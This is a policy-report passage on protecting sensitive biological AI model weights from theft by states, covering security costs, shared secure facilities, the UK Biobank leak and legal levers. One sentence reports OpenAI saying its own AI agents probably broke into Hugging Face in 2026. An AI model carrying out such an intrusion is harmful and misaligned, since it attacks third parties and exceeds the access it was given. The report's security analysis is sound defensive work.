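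The number of developers affects the total cost more than the security level does. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 multiplies the cost by about seven, while moving from five developers to 300 multiplies it by 60. A government could easily afford Level 3 for five developers, at about $6 million a year, and would save very little by choosing Level 2 instead.

The set-up cost for Level 2 is uncertain because it comes from one company's quote, but the five-year total is not very sensitive to it. If set-up actually cost $400,000, the total for each developer would rise from $0.8 million to $1 million.

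Treating each developer as a small organisation makes a much bigger difference to the estimate. With the Department's Level 3 figures for larger organisations, securing each developer would cost about $43 million over five years. Securing five would cost roughly $210 million, and securing 300 almost $13 billion. A university is a large organisation, but the small-organisation figures are more suitable if it can put the laboratory in its own enclave. If the laboratory's network is too closely connected to the rest of the campus, the cost could move towards the higher figures.

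### How far these levels fall short of SL4

Neither level would provide state-grade security. A group that met only CMMC Level 2 would still be below SL3 because it would lack some of the measures RAND lists, such as limits on who can copy the weights and the use of elite outside testers.

CMMC Level 3 at least has the right attackers in mind, but its budget for a small organisation is far too low for SL4. At $86 an hour, one full-time specialist costs about $180,000 a year, so $490,000 would pay for fewer than three. RAND's recommended security teams would cost much more:

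- SL3: 24 people × $180,000 ≈ $4.3 million a year
- SL4: 100 people × $180,000 = $18 million a year

The Department's yearly figure for a *larger* organisation, $4.12 million, is close to the cost of RAND's SL3 team. This suggests that even the expensive version of CMMC Level 3 is closer in cost to SL3 than to SL4.

Staff alone would cost $90 million per developer over five years at SL4. The total would be $450 million for five developers, $4.5 billion for 50 and $27 billion for 300. If ten specialists were enough for a single locked room, staff would cost $9 million per developer over five years, or $45 million for five developers.

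Even this smaller estimate leaves out guards and audited hardware. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which requires at least four people working 40 hours each, or five allowing for holidays and illness. The full cost of SL4 for one small group is probably between $10 million and $100 million over five years, and there is little evidence for a narrower range.

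### Compared with the model and the grant

For most biological models, security would cost far more than training. At the prices used earlier to estimate a state's cost of rebuilding a model, the ten-person group's 3-billion-parameter model would cost about $8,300 to train. Five years at CMMC Level 2 would cost nearly 100 times as much, and five years at Level 3 about 700 times as much. The costs of Level 3 and training are similar only at the scale of Evo 2, which would cost roughly $5 million to train.

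But the training cost leaves out the group's three years of unpublished measurements. Suppose the group has a grant of $500,000 a year for five years, a realistic size for one American biomedical laboratory. Three years of measurements would then have cost about $1.5 million. Level 2 would cost about half as much as the measurements, which might be reasonable, but Level 3 would cost four times as much as the measurements.

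The grant totals $2.5 million, and Level 2 would take almost a third of it. Level 3 would cost more than twice the grant, and SL4 with RAND's full security team would cost 36 times as much. A funder that required Level 3 without paying for it separately would in effect prevent the group from building the model.

### Why small groups pay the most

Much of the cost of security hardly changes with the size of the organisation. The Department says the requirements for protecting "a single document are the same as to protect many documents". A group with one model has to write the same plans and produce the same evidence as a company with 50.

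By the Department's figures, a larger organisation pays only about 10% more than a small one for an outside assessment at Level 2. That works out to more than $10,000 per person for a small organisation of ten people, and about $225 per person for a larger one of 500.

Small organisations also pay more for expertise. The Department assumes that they have no cybersecurity staff and will hire consultants for 176 hours at $260 an hour. It assumes that larger organisations will use their own IT specialists, who cost between $36 and $97 an hour. The estimate for a small organisation also includes 126 hours of a director's time. In a university laboratory, the director is the professor, who would lose about three weeks of research to the assessment.

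Laboratories at a university can reduce these costs by sharing a secure environment. If 20 laboratories shared a CMMC Level 2 environment that cost the same as the one in the model above, each would pay $40,000 over five years instead of $800,000. A real shared environment would be larger and more expensive, but the saving would still be substantial. Sharing works for the NIH rule because many laboratories on a campus use human genomic data. But very few universities are likely to have even two biological models that need protection against a state, so the group with the most sensitive model may have nobody to share with.

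### Costs that the figures leave out

More funding can't quickly fix a shortage of specialists with direct experience of state-level attackers. If each SL4 team needs ten, five developers would need 50 and 300 developers would need 3,000. Universities would compete for them with AI companies, defence contractors and the intelligence services, all of which can usually pay more.

The group would also have to buy an isolated server to replace the shared cluster, and pay someone to repair it. If each new model needed a different machine, the group would face this cost again with every project.

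Partners could add many more sites. Under CMMC, a contractor that passes controlled information to a subcontractor must ensure that the subcontractor also meets the required level. One manufacturer told the November hearing that engineering drawings can't be redacted without losing details that suppliers need. Weights are even harder to divide, because a collaborator who wants to run the model locally needs all of them. If 29% of the projects (the international share in Epoch AI's data) each kept one protected copy abroad, 50 developers would need about 65 sites. An American funder would have little power to inspect the 15 or so abroad.

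The Department's estimates also assume that an organisation passes its assessment on the first attempt. At Level 2, an organisation can pass conditionally if it meets at least 80% of the requirements and the missing ones are of a permitted kind. It then has 180 days to meet the rest. A laboratory that fails outright must pay for more repairs and another assessment.

Delay could cost as much as the security. The Department says its assessors typically plan a visit three to six months ahead, and the group would need time before that to build its enclave. If its researchers had to wait six months to train the model and had nothing else useful to do, the delay would waste $250,000 of their grant. They would probably find other work, but a doctoral student with a fixed end date might have to choose a different project.

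## Moving sensitive models into shared secure facilities

A research group that has no one on its own campus to share security costs with could share them with groups elsewhere. A government or large funder would pay for one or two well-guarded facilities where developers would train and keep their sensitive models. Researchers would travel to the facility or send it their requests, and the model weights would never leave.

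Secure research environments already provide shared, secure access to health data, so their record is the closest guide to how a facility for models might perform. One of them, which gives scientists access to the de-identified health and genetic data of 500,000 British volunteers, closed in April 2026 after people with access to its users' accounts took data out and offered them for sale (UK Biobank, 2026).

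### One project, from admission to retirement

Suppose that before the ten-person group described earlier starts training its protein model, its funder's reviewers decide that the model and the group's unpublished measurements belong in a shared facility.

The facility first checks the ten researchers and signs a contract with their university. The contract settles who owns the weights, who approves new users and what happens when the grant ends. This can take months. A small foundation told Carter and Butchello that it had spent considerable time and money on legal fees to set licensing terms for its datasets, because each contributor wanted something different.

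Next, the group brings in its measurements on an encrypted drive, facility staff scan them, and the university deletes its own copies. The deletion matters as much as the move, because a thief would otherwise target the laboratory's file server. It also has to happen early. UK Biobank let researchers download most of its data from 2012 until 2024, and about 700 institutions have still not confirmed that they deleted their copies after their agreements ended.

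Training would take about 17 days on eight processors, and every intermediate copy of the weights would stay inside the facility. The facility would have to supply whatever software the group needs. When UK Biobank told researchers to work only on its platform, those who study medical images objected that it lacked the right tools, and UK Biobank created exemptions. A similar exemption for a biological model could allow the weights back onto a campus cluster.

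Specialists then test the finished model. If it is less capable than the reviewers feared, the group can remove it from the facility and publish it. Otherwise the model stays in the facility, and outsiders start asking to use it.

A company might want to fine-tune the model on data about its own enzymes. Carter and Butchello note that some APIs accept a user's data for fine-tuning without giving the user the weights, and a facility could offer the same service. The facility would have to keep the new weights and rate them as a separate model, since fine-tuning can restore abilities the developers tried to leave out. The company would also have to trust the facility with its confidential data.

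Staff at a secure facility check every file before it leaves. They would have to treat model weights as carefully as the measurements used for training, because a trained model can sometimes reproduce them. UK Biobank has the same worry about models trained on its volunteers' records.

For peer review, the facility could give a journal's referees temporary accounts on site, or its staff could run tests the referees choose. One US national laboratory already works similarly with a detailed epidemic model. When a federal agency asks about a scenario, the laboratory runs the model and explains the results in a series of briefings.

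When the project ends, the facility deletes the model or moves it to offline storage. The facility can confirm the deletion because it holds the only copies, whereas UK Biobank has to collect promises of deletion from hundreds of institutions. Storing an old model costs little and lets later scientists check the published results, but it gives a thief more to steal.

### Who may use a model, and in what form

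Carter and Butchello's framework for NTI matches each of its four risk levels to the users who may have access.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

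The checks build on one another:

- To confirm that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the host checks an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group.
- To accept that the user has a reason, it also makes a call or inspects a government identity document, and looks for publications, conference talks or other signs of scientific work.
- To accept a specific project, it also reads the grant documents, checks that the institution supports or oversees the work, and contacts someone else there who knows the plans.

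At Levels 3 and 4, the licence should forbid users from passing the model on. The developer can also restrict the full model to protected computers that block downloads, as a shared facility would.

When an ordered sequence resembles a pathogen or toxin, companies that make DNA already often ask for a signature from the customer's biosafety officer and documents proving that the customer's institution is legitimate. Carter and Butchello ask for less because a biological AI model supplies only information. The companies' stricter checks seem worth copying for a model that needs protection against a state.

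Even those checks would mainly catch impostors. An intelligence service can recruit a real scientist with a post, a publication record and a grant, and the colleague who confirms the project may do so honestly. The checks can also turn away people who deserve access. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer ones, particularly in the Global South, and one wanted a person to decide instead of an automated system.

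### Six organisations that tried it

Before they designed the framework, Carter and Butchello interviewed six organisations that had restricted access to biological data or models, or were considering it.

| Organisation | What it restricts | Who gets access | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small international organisation | A tool and data from a study of DNA-order screening | Planned tiers, based on identity, affiliation and reason | Staff time and legal fees |
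| Small foundation | Datasets for training AI | Partners, mostly ones it already knows | Licences, legal fees and hosting fees |
| US national laboratory | Biodefence data, generative models and linked laboratory systems | Vetted partners, with supervised visits for the linked systems | Scientists' preference for openness; no standard way to judge risk |
| International vaccine collaboration | Virus databases and models | Partners under contract; wider access still being planned | Governance across countries, export controls and liability |
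| Funder that also develops models | Databases and models for health research | Possibly users with academic credentials, through an API | Little guidance on judging risk |
| US national laboratory | A detailed model of epidemics in the United States | Federal agencies, through briefings | Limited computing capacity; few journals will publish the results |

Both small organisations struggled to pay for lawyers and staff or for hosting. The national laboratories had no such trouble and were confident that they could host even very large biological models, draw up the contracts and vet the users.

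That confidence is encouraging, but it comes from two laboratories judging themselves. The interviews covered access, so they are weak evidence on whether either laboratory could protect an outsider's model from a foreign intelligence service. Capacity may also be a problem, because the epidemic model needs so much computing that few people can use it.

### What an API protects

Users who access a model through an API don't receive its weights, so they can't copy the model, remove its safeguards or give it to someone else. The host can look for unusual numbers or patterns of requests and close suspicious accounts. An API also helps scientists who lack the computing power or programming skill to run the model themselves, so Carter and Butchello see it as a way to widen access as well as control it.

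An ordinary API offers much less protection against a capable state that attacks the host, because its server is connected to the internet. It also can't prevent an approved user from sharing the model's answers, and a user who collected enough of them might be able to train an imitation of the model.

A few of Carter and Butchello's interviewees hoped that an API with basic user checks would make it harder for AI agents to use these tools. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that barriers built into the tools are ineffective against today's agents. The host therefore also has to know which person is responsible for each account.

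A facility that aims for SL4 could keep the model offline and process requests in batches. Users would submit requests to a separate online computer, and staff would carry them in and bring the checked answers out, perhaps twice a day. A day's wait would frustrate a chemist who wanted to test one idea after another, but would hardly matter to someone who needs 50 designs to try in the laboratory next month.

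### How data left UK Biobank's closed platform

UK Biobank built its platform partly because its genome data had become too large to download. Scientists could still download most other data until 2024, and some accidentally published data along with their analysis code. Geekweek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*, which summarises a Guardian investigation, reports that UK Biobank sent the code-sharing site GitHub about 80 legal requests to remove such files in the second half of 2025. One exposed file covered more than 400,000 people. In its own statement, UK Biobank said it had suspended a major US university because one researcher there was careless with the data.

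In mid-2024, UK Biobank moved new projects onto the platform and blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers could still export their results, which they need for publication, but nobody checked whether files labelled as results contained volunteers' records.

In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank staff found three listings that appeared to offer volunteers' records. They believe someone altered and then exported the data in each case, and that nobody bought the data. In two cases, the project leaders said someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account.

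UK Biobank says the incident did not involve hacking. An intelligence service could have used the same route, since it would have needed only one registered researcher to lend an account. UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed the listings. Afterwards it had to rely largely on what the hospitals told it, because it had little chance to verify what they said independently.

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, halted calculations in progress and told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. In mid-November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) still described a phased reopening as a plan, with stricter vetting of researchers and their institutions. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a session on 16 December about the staged reopening and what they may export from the platform.

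According to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*, the platform's new controls include manual file checks, limits on data transfers, mandatory two-factor login and automatic logout after 15 minutes of inactivity. RAND lists multifactor login at SL1, so a platform that is only now requiring it was far from state-grade security.

UK Biobank estimated that checking the files manually at its scale would take more than 80 full-time staff, or roughly one for every 360 researchers. It is therefore buying an automated system, which it expects to have in early 2027.

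Automated checks may help less with biological models. Software can search a file for rows that look like a volunteer's medical record, but a new protein design has no such recognizable format, and a specialist may need to work out what it could do. However, a facility with a few hundred users could check files by hand more thoroughly than UK Biobank can.

### Choosing a host

No existing type of host rates well on every criterion. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the interviews, UK Biobank's experience and RAND's requirements.

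| Host | Security | Cost | Speed | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national laboratory | Closest to SL4 | Low if it has spare secure space | Slow admission; possible wait for computers | Weak among some foreign scientists |
| Health-data environment | Designed for privacy; probably below SL3 | Moderate, but checks need many staff | Fast after admission, except for exports | Good, but easily damaged by a leak |
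| Commercial cloud | Standard service probably below SL4 | Low at first; rises with use | Fast | Depends on the company and its country |
| Model hub | Registration and a licence, then a download | Very low | Almost immediate | Good among developers |

A model hub such as Hugging Face can ask users to register and accept a licence, but it usually then gives them the weights. This arrangement, called managed access, suits models at Risk Level 2. It can't keep a model away from a state, because the state's agents can register and get the weights too.

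Some health-data environments run on commercial clouds. UK Biobank's platform, for example, is supplied by an American software company and runs on cloud computers in the United Kingdom. Even if a specialised cloud provider could meet the SL4 storage rules, the facility would need its own staff to vet users and check files.

The national laboratories, especially those that work on nuclear weapons, start with the largest advantage because they already have guarded sites and the kind of staff reliability programme that SL4 requires. No university could create such a programme for one research group.

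The US Genesis Mission may offer a way to move models into shared secure facilities. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with scientific data and AI models on a shared platform. Before relying on it, an official should ask the Department of Energy whether the platform will store a university's unreleased weights, at what security level, and who else could use them.

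The United Kingdom announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. According to the government's text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, the Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly computing, model credits and access to their models. The Lab will work on detecting biological threats and developing vaccines and treatments. Basecamp Research, a British company, will give it access to biological AI models.

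That announcement does not list guarding other developers' models among the Lab's tasks, and the Lab could not easily pay for it. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Reid, 2026) reports public funding of $134 million, about as much as a fully staffed secure facility might cost for five years. But the Lab will be an independent non-profit with close links to government agencies, and a similar organisation might suit scientists who don't want a government department to hold their models.

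### What one facility would cost

The estimate for a new facility starts from the on-site cost model, in which a security specialist costs $180,000 a year. It compares a full security team of 100 people, as RAND suggests for SL4, with a lean team of 30. The equivalent lean team on site is ten specialists, which might be enough for one locked room, but a shared facility would need more because it would have more rooms, more users and more to steal.

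| Cost over five years | Full team | Lean team |
|---|---|---|
| Security specialists | $90 million | $27 million |
| Two guard posts, staffed by ten people at $80,000 a year | $4 million | $4 million |
| Ten staff for admissions, contracts and computers | $9 million | $9 million |
| Building work and audited hardware | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total before the first model arrives | $123 million | $60 million |

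The building figure is a guess, and the guards' pay is an assumption. Each model adds about $2 million over five years. Eight processors running constantly at $2.50 an hour each would cost $0.9 million. One employee who splits their time between checking exports and helping users would cost $0.9 million, and travel might add $0.2 million.

Protecting one model on its developer's own premises would cost about $12 million with ten specialists, one guard post and $1 million of hardware. With a team of 100 it would cost about $93 million. The shared facility becomes cheaper once the number of models exceeds:

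facility's fixed cost ÷ (on-site cost per model − facility's cost per model)

With lean teams, the two arrangements cost the same at 60 ÷ (12 − 2) = 6 models. With full teams, they cost the same at 123 ÷ (93 − 2), or about 1.4 models, so the shared facility is cheaper from the second model.

| Models | On site, 10 specialists each | Shared, 30 specialists | On site, 100 specialists each | Shared, 100 specialists |
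|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 million | $62 million | $93 million | $125 million |
| 5 | $60 million | $70 million | $465 million | $133 million |
| 10 | $120 million | $80 million | $930 million | $143 million |
| 20 | $240 million | $100 million | $1.9 billion | $163 million |

For five models, the upper limit that the Global Risk Index suggests, the cheaper arrangement depends on whether ten specialists are enough to secure one laboratory. If they are, five separate sites would cost about $10 million less than a shared facility. If each site needs RAND's full team, the shared facility would cost more than $300 million less. If the shared building and hardware cost $60 million instead of $20 million, the break-even point with ten-specialist teams would rise from six models to ten.

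A secure wing in a national laboratory could be much cheaper, since the laboratory already has guards and vetting procedures. Ten specialists, five other staff and $5 million of building work would cost $18.5 million over five years. If each model added $2 million, the wing would be cheaper than lean on-site protection for two or more models. This assumes that the laboratory has spare space and does not charge for its existing security, so a funder should get a quote before relying on the figure.

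Desks would probably limit capacity before computers did. A facility with 20 desks, open 240 days a year, has 4,800 desk-days. If each model has ten developers who each spend 24 days a year on site, it uses 240 desk-days, so the facility has room for 20 models. With 20 models, the lean version would cost $5 million per model over five years. That is slightly less than a small organisation would spend on CMMC Level 3, which would provide weaker security.

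Sharing a facility also eases the shortage of specialists who have faced state-level attackers, because five developers could rely on one team of ten instead of needing 50 between them.

### One rich target

One objection is that a facility with 20 sensitive models gives a state a single place to attack and a strong reason to attack it. Hosts of many models do attract attackers. OpenAI said in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own AI agents had probably carried out a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

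Some invented probabilities help to judge the objection. Suppose that five laboratories each have a 30% chance, independently of the others, of losing their model to a state within five years. The state would get 1.5 models on average and would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of getting at least one. Now suppose that a shared facility has a 10% chance of a break-in that exposes all five models. The average loss falls to 0.5 models and the chance of losing any falls to 10%, but the chance of losing all five rises from 0.2% to 10%.

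The facility therefore reduces the average loss as long as it is harder to break into than a typical laboratory. It would be the worse choice if storing the models together attracted so much effort from attackers that the facility became as easy to break into as a laboratory, or if losing five models together were far more harmful than losing them separately. The host can reduce the risk of losing them together by giving each model its own isolated computers, keys and approved staff, so that one corrupt employee or stolen password can't expose all of them.

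Insiders are harder to deal with. Chan and colleagues single them out because they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. A shared facility has more users than a laboratory, and most of them work for other organisations. UK Biobank, for example, could ban a hospital after an incident but could not discipline the person who had borrowed someone else's account.

### Foreign users and queues

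Many biological models are international projects, so groups would often have to persuade foreign partners to use the facility. Carter and Butchello report that some international scientists might find it hard to take part in a platform run by a US national laboratory or another part of the US government. One interviewee added that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation, a fear that could also discourage Americans.

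An independent non-profit host would remove some of this distrust, though it would still have to obey the laws of the country it operates in. Allied governments could instead run two facilities and let each project choose one. A second facility with a lean team would add about $60 million over five years, which would be poor value if each facility held only three models. Keeping every model at both sites would be even worse, because a thief could then target the less secure site.

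Queues for export checks are easier to fix. Half of one employee's time for each model is about 900 hours a year. If each export takes two hours to check, that covers 450 exports a year, or about nine a week. If users submit 12 a week, the backlog grows by three every week and reaches 78 after six months, which is almost nine weeks of work. Doubling the staff hours for checking would cost another $90,000 a year, which is small compared with the facility's fixed costs. The funder has to provide the money in advance, because a new checker needs vetting and training before starting work.

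A total shutdown would do more damage than a queue. Within weeks of the UK Biobank closure, researchers reported that they had missed conference submissions and might miss thesis deadlines. If a facility for biological models had to close for six months during an outbreak, vaccine researchers could lose access to all the models they needed at once. The host should agree in advance where the most important models would run in an emergency, and keep that second site staffed and tested.

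Developers would also have to agree to use the shared facility. A group that can train its model on eight rented processors may see little benefit in moving to a guarded building where it has to book a desk, and it could publish the weights before anyone asked it to move.

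## Making protection binding through grants, laws, export rules and journals

A secure facility protects only the models that developers bring to it, and nearly every developer is now free not to use one or to publish the weights first. Binding rules therefore have to require security from the day training starts and permission before release. Existing rules require only a little of that security and almost never require permission.

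According to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, the United States has no comprehensive federal regime requiring security standards for model weights, review before deployment, outside audits or incident reports. To require these measures, officials would have to adapt rules written for defence contractors, virus laboratories and large AI companies, or persuade Congress to pass a new law.

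### Grant conditions

A funding agency can act earlier than any other authority because it can set its terms before a project starts. For a sensitive model, the award would name the machine or facility that may hold the weights and unpublished data, specify who must approve copies, and require the agency's consent before release. The award would also pay for the security, and the agency could stop payments if the group broke the terms. NIH's genomic-data rule already works roughly this way, as does CMMC through defence contracts.

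The general American rules on research security are much looser. They stem from National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which President Trump signed in January 2021 to protect government-funded research from foreign interference. Under the White House's 2024 guidelines for carrying it out, a university or non-profit institute that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must run a research-security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel and staff training, including on export controls. This requirement applies to the institution as a whole and sets no level of protection for any particular file, so a university could comply while the ten-person group's weights stayed on the shared cluster. An institute below the $50 million threshold doesn't have to comply.

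A newer government-wide policy, which NIH released on 28 July 2026, carries heavier penalties. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that institutions must check all proposed and ongoing life-sciences research against the policy, name a responsible official and train researchers every year. An institution that breaks the rules may lose its funding, become ineligible for new awards for up to five years, and face a False Claims Act case if it falsely certified compliance. Five years without federal money would cost the ten-person group its entire $2.5 million grant, which should deter a professor more than a settlement that the university pays.

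However, the policy mostly does not restrict model training. The virologist Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that purely computational work is still allowed unless it involves an "entity of concern", a category the policy had not yet specified. But the rules apply if the computation results in a biological agent that meets the definition. The White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

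Extending this policy is probably the quickest way to bind American universities. Institutions already have to screen every life-sciences project, so an agency could add the question about pathogen data described earlier. The question would need more careful wording than the policy's. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague language could cause confusion. A question about the type of training data is easier to answer than one about a model's consequences for society.

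Grant conditions don't cover developers who don't need the grant. A start-up with a federal small-business award would have to comply, but one funded by venture capital alone would not. Private donors set up Arc Institute, which led the work on Evo 2. If a few large foundations copied the federal terms into their own grants, that would close much of the gap. According to Mondaq, institutions must also monitor certain research that the government does not fund, so a university might have to apply the rules to a donor's project. The conditions don't apply to foreign groups unless they are partners on an American award.

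Evasion would usually be discovered late. A funder could compare the data a group declared with the methods section of its eventual paper, and ask the computing centre what ran on its machines. A professor who moved a model into a spin-out company would leave records in company registers and conflict-of-interest forms. If a student kept a copy of the weights on a laptop, only an inspection or a colleague's complaint would reveal it.

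### AI laws written for large companies

Several governments have passed laws on advanced AI models, and some explicitly mention the security of weights. The table lists the provisions that would determine whether a biology laboratory has to comply.

| Law | Models covered | Developers with the main duties | Research exemption | Duty on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | None, but no university trains at this scale | Publish how the company secures unreleased weights |
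| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same threshold, as amended | The same revenue line, as amended | Accredited universities doing academic research | Much the same as California's |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with the strictest duties above 10^25 operations or by designation | Anyone who places such a model on the EU market | Models developed solely for scientific research, and work before a model reaches the market | Adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk |

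None of the three covers a university group. At the prices used earlier for processor time, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $230 million, more than 90 times the ten-person group's five-year grant. Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, used about a forty-fifth as many operations. SB 53 also defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data and designed for general outputs, a definition that a protein model may not meet. To check whether any other state law, such as Illinois's SB 315, covers a laboratory, an official should first read its definitions of "model" and "developer."

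The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, but Evo 2 would still fall short of it by a factor of four or five. A European institute that trained a model only for its own science would be exempt however large the model. China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, also leave out development that is never offered to the Chinese public. Even a company under the strictest European duties doesn't have to aim for state-grade security. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies decide which attackers they will defend against, though they must include outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders.

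Lowering the thresholds would not help. The ten-person group's model would take 3.6 × 10^21 operations to train, so a rule that covered it would need a threshold of around 10^21. A training run of that size costs about $2,300, and the rule would cover a large part of computational biology. Evasion is hardly an issue, because biologists have no reason to hide training runs that the laws don't cover.

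### Export controls and the 1985 directive

Export controls apply to everyone in the country, including a start-up with no public money, but a Cold War compromise makes them harder to use on research. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open university research, and some wanted to restrict it. President Reagan settled the argument in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The directive keeps the products of such research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the research.

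The Commerce Department's export regulations put the same idea into law through the fundamental research exclusion. The controls do not apply to technology and software that come out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, or to work that is already published.

Under this exclusion, a laboratory needs no licence for model weights it intends to publish. If it responsibly decides to keep them private, it may lose the exclusion for those weights. The same can happen when a university accepts a grant that restricts publication. American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A professor with doctoral students from four countries might then need to check for licences before the group could continue its work. Universities refuse publication restrictions partly for this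 reason, so a funder that wants private weights should settle the export question with the Commerce Department first.

Few biological weights would need a licence for most destinations today, because no specific control covers them. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a control on the weights of the largest closed AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not on open-weight models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it.

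The rule would have missed every biological model whose size is publicly known, even if it had been in force. It does show how regulators could draft an export control on weights, and a new version could list models by their training data instead of their size. But the exemption for open weights would be hard to drop without abandoning NSDD-189. The EU's export rules for dual-use technology have a similar gap because they exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain.

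A more basic limitation of export controls is that they punish developers who hand over model weights but set few requirements for guarding those weights against theft. A group that kept its weights on an ordinary cluster and lost them to an intelligence service would not have exported anything in the usual sense.

Enforcement would also be difficult because half a gigabyte of weights can leave in an ordinary file transfer, without passing through customs as a shipment of machine tools would. The first sign of a breach might be a foreign paper with results suspiciously similar to the protected model's, and by then a prosecution would not recover the weights.

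### Licensing: the select agent precedent

The Federal Select Agent Program comes closest to what a regime for biological models would need. It licenses American laboratories to possess, use or transfer any of roughly 60 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Congress began regulating transfers in 1996 and extended the rules to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the programme together. It covers universities, companies and government laboratories regardless of who pays for the work, which no grant condition can do.

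A laboratory goes through these steps:

1. It registers with one of the two agencies, lists the agents it will hold and names an official who is responsible for compliance.
2. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Approval lasts for up to three years.
3. The laboratory writes security, safety and incident-response plans, and keeps an inventory of its agents.
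4. Government inspectors visit before registration and at least once in each three-year registration period.
5. The laboratory reports any theft, loss or release immediately.

For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, laboratories must also assess staff before granting access and keep assessing them afterwards. The 2002 law set civil fines of up to $500,000 for an institution, and some violations are crimes.

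About 230 organisations are now registered, which is fewer than the 300 developers in the largest version of the cost model but several times the number that a carefully chosen list would contain. The government has therefore already shown that it can inspect enough laboratories, but it has not caught every failure. In 2015 the Army discovered that for more than a decade a registered site in Utah had been sending out live anthrax samples that were supposed to be dead.

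The programme also provides the best available measurement of how such rules affect science. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws, using Klebsiella, a common bacterium outside the rules, as a control. More people published on both pathogens after 2002, and more organisations worked together, contrary to many scientists' predictions that research would shrink or become confined to a few approved institutions.

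The damage was to efficiency, with research funding per paper rising two- to fivefold. Turnover among authors was also higher than in the control group. American researchers collaborated more with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but less on anthrax research that did not need live, virulent bacteria. The drop in anthrax collaboration is worrying for biological models because the rules appear to have discouraged partnerships in work that posed little danger.

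The cost figure probably overstates the effect of the rules alone. After the 2001 letters, Congress greatly increased biodefence spending, and some of the money went to buildings and product development, which produce few papers. A field whose funding rises suddenly often publishes less per dollar even without new rules. But if the ten-person group's output per dollar fell by only half, its $500,000 a year would buy what $250,000 had bought before, and it would still have to pay for the security itself.

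Software differs from pathogens in several ways that matter for regulation. Growing more bacteria from a vial takes a laboratory and the skill to use it, whereas anyone can copy a file perfectly in a few minutes. The original file stays where it was, so an inventory that would reveal a missing vial would not reveal a copied file. Inspectors can also work from a list of named pathogens that changes slowly. Developers could make a dozen fine-tuned versions of one model in a week, and a regulator would have to decide whether each needed a new registration. The programme's rules currently cover a pathogen's physical genetic material in some cases, but not digital files of its sequence.

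Unregistered laboratories would also be harder to find. Someone who wants a select agent must usually get it from a supplier, a registered laboratory or nature, whereas a group with public data and eight processors could train a model without telling anyone. A regulator would learn of most violations when an unregistered group described a protected type of model in a preprint.

Congress could still borrow the parts that transfer well, such as registration regardless of funding, government vetting, named officials and compulsory reporting of thefts. Requiring a licence to publish would be harder. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, although the government may regulate it for good enough reasons. It is less clear how this applies to weights, because people can't read them as they can read code. A law that required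 developers to secure unpublished weights would probably be easier to defend in court than one that stopped them from publishing. Grant terms avoid some of this difficulty because researchers agree to them in exchange for money.

### Journals, model hubs and pledges

Journals have considerable power over academics, who may meet a journal's demands even when they ignore their university's security rules. In 2003 the editors of several leading journals agreed that they might modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits. A journal could similarly ask authors where they kept the model's weights and whether anyone had assessed the model before they decided to release it.

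Asking the question would cost a journal almost nothing, but it would come after training, when a state may already have stolen the weights. Authors often post a preprint before they submit the paper, and although a journal could easily see such evasion, it would be too late to undo it. Start-ups that keep their methods secret would never be asked. A journal would also have to accept papers whose weights stay private. Otherwise it would push authors to release the weights, which the funder wanted to prevent.

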